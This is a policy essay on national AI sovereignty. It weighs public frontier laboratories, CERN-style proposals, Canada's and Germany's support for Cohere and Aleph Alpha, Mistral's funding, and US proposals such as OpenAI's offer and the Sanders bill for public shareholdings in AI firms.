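They expected a government laboratory to fail unless it had enough money to work at the cutting edge, freedom from ordinary civil service rules, a technical expert in charge and strong security. They thought it better not to fund the laboratory at all than to fund it too little to matter internationally.

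The state would presumably own any models Sentinel trained, while private developers would keep their own models and give Sentinel access for testing. Developers could stop cooperating at any time unless the law required them to continue, which Blair and Hague suggested it might eventually do. Sentinel's staff could leave for better-paid jobs.

Britain has built part of a frontier laboratory, the AI Safety Institute, which it set up in November 2023 and later renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute tests leading models, often before their release, but does not train competing ones. Its work is good evidence that a government can do serious testing on a small fraction of a frontier laboratory's budget, as long as developers give it access to their models.

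### A CERN for AI

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credits the American scientist Gary Marcus with calling for an AI equivalent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Each member country pays a share of CERN's cost, and scientists from all of them use its machines.

People now use "CERN for AI" to mean very different things. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a count of 14 prominent proposals, from a safety testing institute to a joint project to build frontier models. The post argues that a new laboratory building frontier models would stay two or three generations behind private developers unless they paused. That is an educated guess, but a reasonable one given the figures on computing power.

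The most detailed European proposal, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, calls for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years to build trustworthy AI. A country that covered a quarter of this would pay between €2.5 billion and €2.9 billion a year. Large European countries could afford that, but none could easily fund the whole project. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that an international project would have more legitimacy than a national one, especially if its members were democracies from every region.

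Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who direct a network of European AI laboratories, complain in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the idea. Their criticism is fair for the gigafactories, a plan to spend a similar sum on machines without a common research programme.

The comparison with CERN understates the difficulty of running a government AI laboratory. CERN had no commercial competitors, because its discoveries in particle physics could not be sold. An AI laboratory would compete with rich companies for staff and chips, and its machines would be out of date within a few years.

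The members would own the models jointly, and leaving would be more complicated than at CERN. When Spain left CERN in 1969, before returning in 1983, the accelerators stayed in place. A country leaving an AI laboratory could take a copy of the model weights, so the treaty would have to specify whether that is allowed. The treaty would also need to stop the host country from switching off the machines or barring foreign members from using them. CERN's premises already have legal protection against interference by the Swiss and French authorities.

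*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Such a partnership could reach the frontier much sooner, since the best laboratories are already American. But allies would depend on the government that cut off their access in June 2026, so they would need binding rights to the models before paying.

### Renting out public computers

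A government can also buy computers, or time on them, and let researchers and companies train their own models. Britain does this through computing grants to start-ups, and the EU runs 19 "AI factories", which are smaller than the gigafactories it is planning.

Users normally own the models they train, and they can move to a commercial cloud or sell their companies to foreign buyers. The state keeps any machines it owns, but at the gigafactories it will have only the computing time it has paid for. This design is the cheapest to start and the easiest to stop, but it gives the public the weakest claim on the results. Requiring users to publish their model weights would strengthen that claim, though many companies would then rent computing elsewhere.

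### Which public aims need a model at the frontier?

Most of the research that markets neglect does not require a frontier AI laboratory. Scientists can study how models store facts or why they make mistakes on an open model like Apertus, and its published training data make it better for some of this work than a stronger closed model. Training students, serving languages with few speakers and giving officials experience do not require a frontier laboratory either. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems, but researchers can study it if developers give them secure access.

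Open access is easier for a laboratory some distance behind the frontier. Blair and Hague wanted tight security at Sentinel to keep dangerous models from leaking. A public laboratory with a model as good at hacking as the best private ones could not responsibly publish the weights, so it would have to give up much of the openness that justified it.

Independent testing needs access to frontier models that others built, and a law can require developers who want to sell in the country to provide it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly argues that Europe can lead on assurance (checks on how frontier systems are used) without winning the race to build them.

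A government that wants a secure supply of AI needs frontier models only for some uses. A hospital that summarises patients' notes could manage with a model a year or two old. Free Chinese models already meet that need, so a public model has to be better or more trustworthy than those to justify its cost. Cyber defence, however, needs the newest models. A government would also have to be near the frontier to gain bargaining power or earn the profits of a leading AI firm.

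For a country of Britain's size, a testing institute and public computing for open research are well worth paying for, but a national frontier laboratory is not. The laboratory would cost at least £8 billion a year on the estimate above, mainly to secure cyber defence and bargaining power, and might still fall behind. A group of countries could afford to try if it valued those two aims highly enough, but the European proposal's budget of about €10 billion a year would probably buy a good model some way behind the leaders.

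## How do smaller AI powers keep their firms without buying them?

Canada, Germany and France each have, or recently had, a company that trains large language models. None of these countries could easily pay for a frontier laboratory, so they have tried to keep their companies in cheaper ways. A government can sign large purchasing contracts, encourage a friendly company at home or in an allied country to invest, or support a merger with an allied country's firm.

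A country has kept a firm if people there still decide what it builds, its research jobs remain there, its intellectual property (including model weights) stays under that country's law, and customers can keep using the service even if a foreign government objects. A firm can pass some of these tests and fail others. A finance ministry may care most about the jobs, while a hospital mainly needs the service to keep running.

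### Purchasing contracts

Government contracts help a young firm raise money without selling itself. Cohere, a Toronto company that trains models for businesses, had annual recurring revenue of $240 million in 2025, when investors valued it at $7 billion, about 29 times that revenue. At the same ratio, a contract worth $10 million a year would add about $290 million to the company's value. Investors would probably pay less for revenue from a customer with political reasons to buy, but the contract could still raise the company's value by much more than the contract itself is worth.

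Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters "We take care of our champions" and cited government contracts as an example, according to heise's *AI Collaboration*. Ottawa put C$240 million into Cohere's Canadian data-centre project, then signed an agreement in 2025 to use the company's tools across the public service. *Cohere's Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Cohere later won its first significant federal contract, from the innovation department, and has been trying to sell to the armed forces.

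A contract also makes the firm more attractive to a foreign buyer, who gets the revenue with the company, so its terms matter as much as its value. If British hospitals bought software from Corbel, the imaginary firm from earlier, their contract could require the models to run on machines in Britain and let the hospitals keep using the installed version for five years after any sale of the company. An American company could still buy Corbel and move its researchers to California, but the hospitals would have five years to find a replacement.

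The main drawback of buying from a national champion is that officials may get a worse product. Cohere's smaller models are fine for searching a ministry's files, but relying on them for cyber defence could leave a government less secure.

### Money from a friendly company

The Schwarz Group, the German company that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, also runs a cloud business called Stackit. It owned part of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company in Heidelberg, and used Aleph Alpha's tools across its own operations. In April 2026 Schwarz committed $600 million (about €500 million) to lead Cohere's next funding round, on the understanding that Cohere and Aleph Alpha would combine.

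A company like Schwarz can be a more patient owner than a venture fund. It also has a commercial reason to want Cohere to survive, because its cloud business, Stackit, competes with the American cloud companies and needs good models to offer.

Schwarz is now Cohere's investor, cloud supplier, sales channel and potential customer. If Schwarz wanted Cohere to favour Stackit over another European cloud, Cohere's managers would find it hard to refuse. Amazon has similar power over Anthropic. Unlike Amazon, Schwarz is German, but that helps Germany only as long as Schwarz and the German government want the same things.

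### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019, the year Cohere started in Toronto. SAP, Bosch and other large German companies backed it, and many Germans hoped it would become a German rival to OpenAI. Aleph Alpha stopped developing its own foundation models (large general-purpose models) in mid-2024 and turned to software that helps clients use AI. It had not announced any new outside funding since November 2023, according to Hemmadi (2026), *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*.

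Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their merger in Berlin on 24 April 2026, with the Canadian and German digital ministers present. Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, as the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* first reported. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls the deal a Cohere acquisition in substance and values the combined company at about $20 billion.

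The split shows how weak Aleph Alpha's position had become. Investors had valued it at about $3 billion in 2023, so a merger at each company's last valuation would have given its owners about 30%. Their 10% share of the $20 billion combined company is worth $2 billion.

Both governments supported the deal, and Germany was to become an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders reassure others. The companies also needed approval from regulators, including the German government, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*. Germany could therefore ask for conditions, which Britain never did when Google bought DeepMind.

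In April the plan was for a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany. When Cohere announced a definitive agreement on 16 September, it said it would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and promised to keep Heidelberg as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, would become chief operating officer. Weinbach would become chief research officer, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). In a press release, Cohere (2026) also mentioned "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty".

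On 26 November the German digital ministry confirmed that, as one of these safeguards, the government will buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro and receive special rights with it, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026). Cohere commits to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany. The ministry has not published the rights in detail, so it is unclear whether they amount to a golden share. The ministry is also considering a larger investment.

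The deal still needed final regulatory approvals in September, and the companies expected it to close by the end of the year. Cohere was "in the final steps" on 29 October, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). Neither company appears to have announced the closing by early December.

### What Canada got for C$1.6 billion

Canada went beyond contracts on 29 October, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would buy up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026) converts this to about US$1.14 billion. The maximum is well above the £500 million with which Britain started its Sovereign AI fund.

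The money is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, led by Schwarz, that values the company at about C$35.7 billion, according to Knauth (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Canada's share should therefore be about 4%. Nvidia and the Canadian telecoms company Bell are also investing.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the conditions of the investment. Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030 and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It must remain incorporated in Canada with a Canadian headquarters, fund research partnerships and keep working with the country's AI safety institute. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere must report regularly on its progress.

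Paying Cohere in stages is sensible because Ottawa can withhold money if the company misses its targets. But Ottawa loses that leverage after the last payment unless the contract includes penalties or lets the government sell its shares back.

The day after Carney's announcement, the Canadian news site The Logic reported that Cohere planned to spend C$4 billion on research and AI infrastructure in Canada. That total may include the C$1.7 billion for computing. The computing commitment alone is slightly more than the government is investing, so Canada has at least made sure that Cohere will spend as much in the country as the government puts in, though much of that money will go to Nvidia or another foreign chip company.

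The published conditions do not require Canadians to own most of Cohere. In April the company said it would remain Canadian-owned, and an unnamed source told BetaKit that it would stay majority Canadian-controlled, with its intellectual property in Canada. That could be hard to sustain. If the whole C$7 billion round is new shares and the valuation includes both that money and Aleph Alpha, new investors would own about 20% of Cohere, Aleph Alpha's owners about 8% and Cohere's earlier shareholders about 72%. Leaving Bell aside, Canadians would need to have held about 63% of Cohere before the deal to own half of it now. Cohere does not publish a full list of its shareholders, so outsiders cannot check whether they did.

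Cohere's shareholders own 90% of the merged company, but some of them are American, so the common description of the company as 90% Canadian-owned is wrong.

### Did Germany keep a firm or lose one?

Germany lost most of the decision-making. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, is in Toronto, and heise expected the Canadians to "clearly have the say". Two senior posts for Aleph Alpha's leaders give Germany more influence than a 10% shareholding normally would, but Cohere's board can replace those leaders.

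Aleph Alpha's jobs are safe for now, since Gomez promised that its staff would grow and Cohere says it needs engineers in Germany to adapt its software for clients there. But Cohere's promises to Canada and Germany could conflict. The combined company will have just over 1,000 employees, so the 1,000 new jobs promised to Canada would roughly double its size. If sales disappoint, Cohere will have to choose between meeting a Canadian target tied to further payments and keeping a German undertaking whose penalties are not public.

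Aleph Alpha had already given up building foundation models, so there was less intellectual property to lose than the word "champion" suggests. In April Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Hemmadi that it was too early to know whether Cohere would keep Aleph Alpha's technology. If Cohere doesn't keep it, the software that German ministries and the German military bought could eventually disappear, even though the Heidelberg office remains.

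Customers may be less likely to lose service. Cohere's models can run on a customer's own machines, even offline, and Stackit will host them in Germany. A German ministry using them would be much less exposed to a foreign order than users of Anthropic's Fable 5 were in June.

Germany lost an independent company in the merger, but it had lost its model developer two years earlier. Without the merger, the company would probably have declined slowly or been sold to a buyer with less reason to stay in Germany, so the merger looks like a reasonable way to save what was left. It would have been a bad deal for a company that was still growing, and other countries should be careful about copying it.

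In October Cohere also bought Aisle, a Czech start-up that uses AI for cyber security. Canadians can see the purchase as a national company expanding, while Czechs may see it as an early sale to a foreign buyer. Cohere's co-development partnerships with LG CNS in South Korea and Fujitsu in Japan leave the local company independent.

### Mistral

Mistral, based in Paris, has stayed independent by taking money from many foreign investors without selling control to any of them. Its shareholders include Nvidia and American venture funds such as Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, has joined several of its funding rounds.

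In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, led a $2 billion round that valued Mistral at $14 billion. It also agreed to use Mistral's AI in its own products and research, according to *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026). ASML invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee, which advises management.

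A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, including the new money, so the new investors received a seventh of the company. If ASML bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to about 9.4%, but Mistral's growth raised the value of that minority stake to almost €2 billion.

Foreign companies have shown interest in more than a minority stake in Mistral. In August 2025 the American press reported internal talks at Apple about buying the company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already said that it was not for sale and that he planned to take it public. By April 2026, according to BetaKit, Elon Musk's xAI and the coding company Cursor had explored a three-way partnership with Mistral. The agreement between xAI and Cursor included an option to buy Cursor, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, has since bought it. The French government would have good reason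 to check any such partnership with Mistral for a similar option.

France's screening law requires government approval for a foreign takeover of an AI firm, so France would not have to rely on Mensch's word. This approval requirement matters more than Bpifrance's shares.

| Test | Canada and Cohere | Germany and Aleph Alpha | France and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | In Toronto | Mostly in Toronto, with some German rights | In Paris |
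| Jobs | 1,000 more promised by 2030 | Undertakings to protect them | Mainly commercial reasons to stay |
| Intellectual property | Reported to stay in Canada | Future of the technology undecided | In France, though many models are open |
| Continuity of service | Strong for installed copies | Strong for installed copies | Strongest for open-weight models |

Friendly capital works best for companies that least need a rescue. Mistral does best overall, but it also started with the strongest business. It could find investors who accepted minority stakes, whereas Aleph Alpha had gone more than two years without announcing new outside money.

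### Is an allied owner safe?

The June 2026 export ban, which cut off America's allies too, is strong evidence that ownership by an ally is considerably worse than ownership at home, though politicians often treat the two as nearly equal. An ally can also pass on pressure from a third country. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China after American lobbying, although ASML is one of Europe's most valuable companies.

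Canada is a more comfortable partner for Germany than the United States is, partly because it shares Germany's fear of being cut off. But Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, and Cohere depends on American chips. In a trade dispute, the US government could ask Canada to restrict Cohere's most capable models, and a future Canadian government might agree.

If that happened, German customers would keep the copies already running on Stackit but lose updates and new models. Berlin's one-euro stake could not override Canadian export law. Germany would get better protection from a contractual right to keep and modify the weights, and from having enough engineers in Heidelberg who know how to modify them.

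European law may not accept allied ownership as sovereign. The EU's cloud and AI legislation defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, but this definition is untested (Stan, 2026, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*). Cohere would have trouble meeting a strict definition, despite its Berlin headquarters. A strict definition would also favour Mistral and reduce the value of the German merger. A loose one might let in American companies with European subsidiaries.

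### If Cohere lists in New York

Gomez said in October 2025 that Cohere could go public "soon", but did not name an exchange. A New York listing would give the company access to far more capital than one in Toronto, and Canada's conditions would still apply.

However, the shareholders would change. If Cohere sold new shares equal to 15% of the enlarged company, every existing stake would shrink by 15%, and early investors could start selling to American funds. Canadian ownership could fall below half even if nobody planned it.

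An American company might then bid for all of Cohere, and the founders could refuse only if they had kept enough votes. Canada has unusually broad power to stop such a bid, because the Investment Canada Act lets ministers reject large foreign takeovers that bring no "net benefit" to the country, as well as those that threaten security. Ministers used the net benefit test in 2010 to reject the Australian mining company BHP's bid for Potash Corporation. Germany could review the sale of the German business, but only on grounds of security or public order.

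If both governments allowed the bid, German ministries that had chosen Cohere to avoid dependence on America would have an American supplier. Their protection would then depend on the change-of-owner terms in their contracts, which are much easier to negotiate now, while Cohere still wants Germany as a customer.

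## Should the public own shares in the leading American AI firms?

Canada and Germany are buying shares in Cohere to keep it from leaving. The United States already has most of the frontier AI firms, so Americans who want the public to own shares in them have different reasons. They want citizens to get part of the profits, and some also want the public to have a vote on what the firms do.

### OpenAI's offer

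OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. The company proposed a "public wealth fund" in a policy paper in April 2026. In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wants every leading American developer to put the same percentage into one fund. His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

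The talks were still "conceptual" after more than a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, and the shares might end up in individual savings accounts instead of a government fund (Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). Neither side has announced an agreement since July, and none of OpenAI's rivals has publicly offered to match the 5%.

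Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). But it supports the general idea, and has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI and investment accounts for every citizen, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for income support if many people lose their jobs.

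President Trump told reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). That same morning his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Trump has given few details. In February 2025 he had also ordered work on a general sovereign wealth fund, but a Cato Institute analyst explains in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the order could not create one.

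### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own a stake ten times as large as the one Altman is offering. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would make large AI companies give half their stock to a federal fund. A company with 1,000 shares would issue 1,000 new ones to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

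The bill covers any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. Alphabet would have to give up Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and the American government would then own half of DeepMind's new parent company. That company would lose the advertising profits that now pay for its research.

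A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, with no more than four from one party. The U.S. Senate text requires the fund's directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and "financial solvency", even at other shareholders' expense. Solvency means only that the company can pay its debts, so these directors would have no duty to earn a return.

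Half the votes would let the commission block any resolution, and it would need the support of only one small shareholder to win a majority. Special founders' shares would probably not protect a company, because the bill takes half of every class of stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that the bill also overrides company charters and the shareholder votes normally needed to issue new stock.

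What Sanders calls a one-time tax would apply again whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff, because the company would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has already paid the tax and now raises $10 billion. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, although the fund paid nothing. The new investors need shares worth $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion instead of $50 billion.

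Those owners would therefore sell new shares only if they expected each dollar raised to add more than two dollars to the company's value. They would prefer to borrow, which is dangerous for a company with large losses. This seems a serious flaw in a bill aimed at firms that raise tens of billions of dollars at a time. Exempting shares sold for cash would fix it.

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June. By August it still had one sponsor and had not moved past the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026). It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so he will have to introduce it again.

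### What each resident would get

The table divides each stake equally among the United States' roughly 340 million residents, using OpenAI's March valuation and Anthropic's $965 billion valuation from May. The last column shows the result if the stakes lost 60% of their value, roughly what Intel's shares lost between June and November 2026.

| Public stake | Value per resident, once | Yearly payment at 5% of value | Yearly payment after a 60% fall |
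|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $125 | $6 | $2.50 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $267 | $13 | $5 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $2,670 | $134 | $53 |
| Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 | $412 |

The $7 trillion estimate comes from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Half the shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would supply only about $900 billion of that. The rest would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other AI businesses, so the two labs would fund about an eighth of the $1,000 cheque.

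The cheque also depends on dividends. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends but admitted that many AI companies make no profit (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). The fund would need $350 billion a year. The companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the private owners would receive the same dividend on their half. Large American companies typically pay annual dividends of 1% to 2% of their market value. At 1%, each resident would get about $206, and Congress would still have to vote to release the money.

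OpenAI's internal forecasts showed a loss of $14 billion in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The company cannot afford to pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell some of its shares to pay out even Altman's $6.

Sanders's office says that if AI valuations fall, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have spent no cash on the shares, but it would own half of every company and so bear half of the fall in value. A smaller yearly payment would also hurt people who had come to rely on it. The same is true of OpenAI's 5% on a much smaller scale.

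The Alaska Permanent Fund holds more than $89 billion for fewer than 750,000 people, or about $120,000 each. It paid $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about a thousandth as much per American, and it would all be in one company, while Alaska's fund holds thousands of investments.

### The Intel stake

Supporters of public shares often cite Intel, where the government took a passive 9.9% stake in August 2025. Intel issued 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. In exchange, the government provided $5.7 billion in factory grants that it had not yet paid out and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. It also gave up its right to share in certain profits from an earlier $2.2 billion grant. In return, it got a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel stops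 owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business.

The government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). By the end of November they had recovered slightly to about $25 billion, a paper gain of $16 billion, or $47 per resident. That is a good result, but it came mostly from the boom in chip shares. Nvidia, which had no grants to trade for stock, bought Intel shares at $23.28 and has also more than doubled its money.

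The government also bought Intel shares at a low point. Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024, according to PBS's *What to know about Trump's bid*, and investors had little hope for it. OpenAI's valuation already assumes enormous success, so its shares have less room to rise.

How the government got the stake is more troubling. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department over the deal. Recently unsealed records from the case include a summary of a department lawyer's offer, prepared for the directors, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). The lawyer said the board could refuse, but that refusal "will have consequences" he could not predict. He also suggested that the directors consider the value of a friend in the administration, including when dealing with customers.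 The board found the terms unattractive but approved them within days.

Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including quicker payment. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law behind the factory grants, allows such a deal. No comparable law covers AI laboratories, but the government could put similar pressure on them because it decides when they may export their models and which models it buys.

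### The case for public shares

Most people live mainly on their wages. If AI takes over much of their work, income will move from wages to the owners of AI companies, and people with no shares will get none of it. A public stake works as insurance because it pays the most if AI companies become extremely profitable, which is also when workers are most likely to need help. This is the best argument for public shares, but the stake has to be large. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, a 5% stake would pay each resident only $63 a year.

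Sanders makes a different argument in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. AI companies trained their models on books, code, conversations and research by millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them, so he thinks the public deserves a share of the wealth. The companies did need that material, and governments funded much of the research behind AI, but that doesn't explain why the public's share should be half. The argument also fits some of the companies badly, such as chipmakers, which don't need people's writing to make their products. And the bill would pay nothing to the many people outside America whose writing trained the models, though it would pay $1,000 even to Americans who had never written anything.

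Sanders also wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI. The government can already do that by law without owning shares, as the June 2026 export ban showed. But a public director would hear about plans months before regulators do, and could object to decisions that no law covers, such as a product designed to replace a whole occupation. Congress could get much of the same benefit by requiring companies to disclose such plans.

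In practice, the president and the leaders of Congress would control the public's say in these firms, because they choose the commissioners. Voters who like the idea under one government should consider whether they would still like it if the other party made the appointments.

AI firms have their own reasons to offer the public shares. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that people distrust the large AI firms, and that a firm might lose less by giving up a little equity than by facing harsh regulation or a break-up later. Some investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. The timing supports their view, since the talks became public six days after OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

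### Can an owner regulate fairly?

If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, a government with 5% of OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12.50 per resident, which is unlikely to change anyone's vote in Congress. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and a senator who supported the rule would be voting to reduce every voter's yearly payment by about $100. The conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them is therefore severe only when the stake is large enough to matter to people's incomes.

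Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, makes this objection from the left. They share the senator's aims but prefer taxes to public shareholding, because they expect a government with AI shares to loosen regulations and tolerate monopolies. They point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy.

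Norway is a weak example for their argument. Its wealth fund invests only abroad, and the state gets most of its oil money from its own oilfields and from a 78% tax on oil profits. A heavy tax can evidently make a government as dependent on an industry as shares do. The United States takes 21% of every company's profits in corporation tax, so it already has a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

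Corporation tax applies to all companies alike, whereas shares in one firm give the government a reason to prefer it to its rivals. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, worry that officials would favour such a firm when they buy software or enforce the law. This worry seems justified in Intel's case, since the Commerce Secretary reportedly called other companies to urge them to use its chips. Altman's plan for all the leading developers to contribute shares would reduce favouritism among them, but a new competitor would still face a government that owned part of every established firm.

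A stake in every firm could also weaken competition between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each gain by taking customers from the others, but a fund that owns half of all three gains nothing when a customer switches. The Sanders bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals' behaviour. That would stop an open instruction to raise prices, but directors who answer to the same seven people might still compete less aggressively.

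Critics also expect the government to rescue companies it partly owns. Lichtenberg calls a stake in firms that lose billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer". The Sanders bill bans using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could vote to use other money, and would have a motive to do so if millions of people's cheques were shrinking. However, the government rescued AIG in 2008 without having owned any of it, and might do the same for a large enough AI company whoever its shareholders were.

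Huddleston and DeHaven also warn that a government with directors on an AI company's board could press the company to change its chatbot's answers about politics or hand over users' questions, a risk that does not arise with steelmakers. A stake with no votes and no directors would give officials much less opportunity to do this.

### Would a forced transfer be legal, and would firms leave?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The law professor Ilya Somin, whom Huddleston and DeHaven cite, argues that seizing half of a company's stock is confiscation even if Congress calls it a tax. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal programme was taking property when it made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, which closely resembles making a company hand over shares.

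Defenders could reply that Congress has very broad power to tax, and that courts have almost never treated a tax as a taking. The bill takes no existing shares from anybody. It classifies the tax as an excise, a tax on an activity, because the Constitution makes direct taxes on property almost impossible to collect. But the tax depends on what the company is worth, not on how much AI work it does, so a court may well see it as a tax on property. The bill would face years of litigation and has a good chance of losing. OpenAI's gift would avoid these problems if it were truly voluntary, although its other shareholders might sue the directors for giving away $42.6 billion.

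According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would still apply to a company that registered abroad if it kept its management in the United States or mostly the same shareholders. Moving an established laboratory would also be hard, because it has thousands of staff and enormous data centres in America.

New companies are more mobile. If investors expect every successful AI start-up to give up half its stock once its sales pass $200 million, they will pay roughly half as much for its shares today. Founders would bear that loss, as they would under a ban on foreign bidders. Some would start their companies in London or Toronto instead, and the governments discussed in the previous section would welcome them. A 5% contribution would have a much smaller effect, and few people would emigrate because of it.

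### How well do partly state-owned companies perform?

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that even minority state ownership reliably harms technology companies. Its first example is Deutsche Telekom, in which the German government kept a large stake after privatisation began in 1996. R Street blames that stake for Germany's slow broadband, arguing that state backing gave the company less reason to replace its copper network. It contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where competition produced faster networks. But the Swedish and Norwegian governments also owned large parts of their main telecoms companies, Telia and Telenor, so state ownership alone cannot explain the difference. The rules that let competitors into each market probably mattered more.

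The Airbus example is more balanced. France and Germany interfered in the company for years, and when its A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, their leaders bargained over which country would lose jobs. R Street puts the initial loss at $7 billion. It also concedes that Airbus has had "mixed results", which somewhat understates its success, since Airbus now delivers more airliners each year than Boeing. State money created a competitor where private investors had not, but American AI already has several well-funded competitors, so the success of Airbus is a weak argument for public shares in OpenAI.

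R Street's third case, Renault, is the most relevant to a passive stake. In 2015 the carmaker's board wanted every share to carry one vote. The French government, which preferred double votes for long-term shareholders such as itself, spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake from 15% to almost 20% and defeated the board. A government that promises to be a passive minority shareholder can later buy more shares or change the law.

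Three examples chosen by an opponent of state ownership cannot show what usually happens. R Street also cites OECD research on state-owned enterprises, but much of it concerns companies that governments control outright. Boardman and Vining's *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (1989) is more relevant to partial public ownership because it compared private, state-owned and mixed companies among the largest industrial firms outside the United States. The mixed companies did substantially worse than the private ones and were no more profitable than the fully state-owned ones.

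Later research found better results for small stakes. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, 2013) studied Brazilian companies in which the state development bank held minority shares. These stakes raised profitability and increased investment by companies that had good projects but could not raise the money for them. The benefit shrank as Brazil's financial markets developed. American AI firms can raise money more easily than almost any companies in history, so they should expect little of this benefit.

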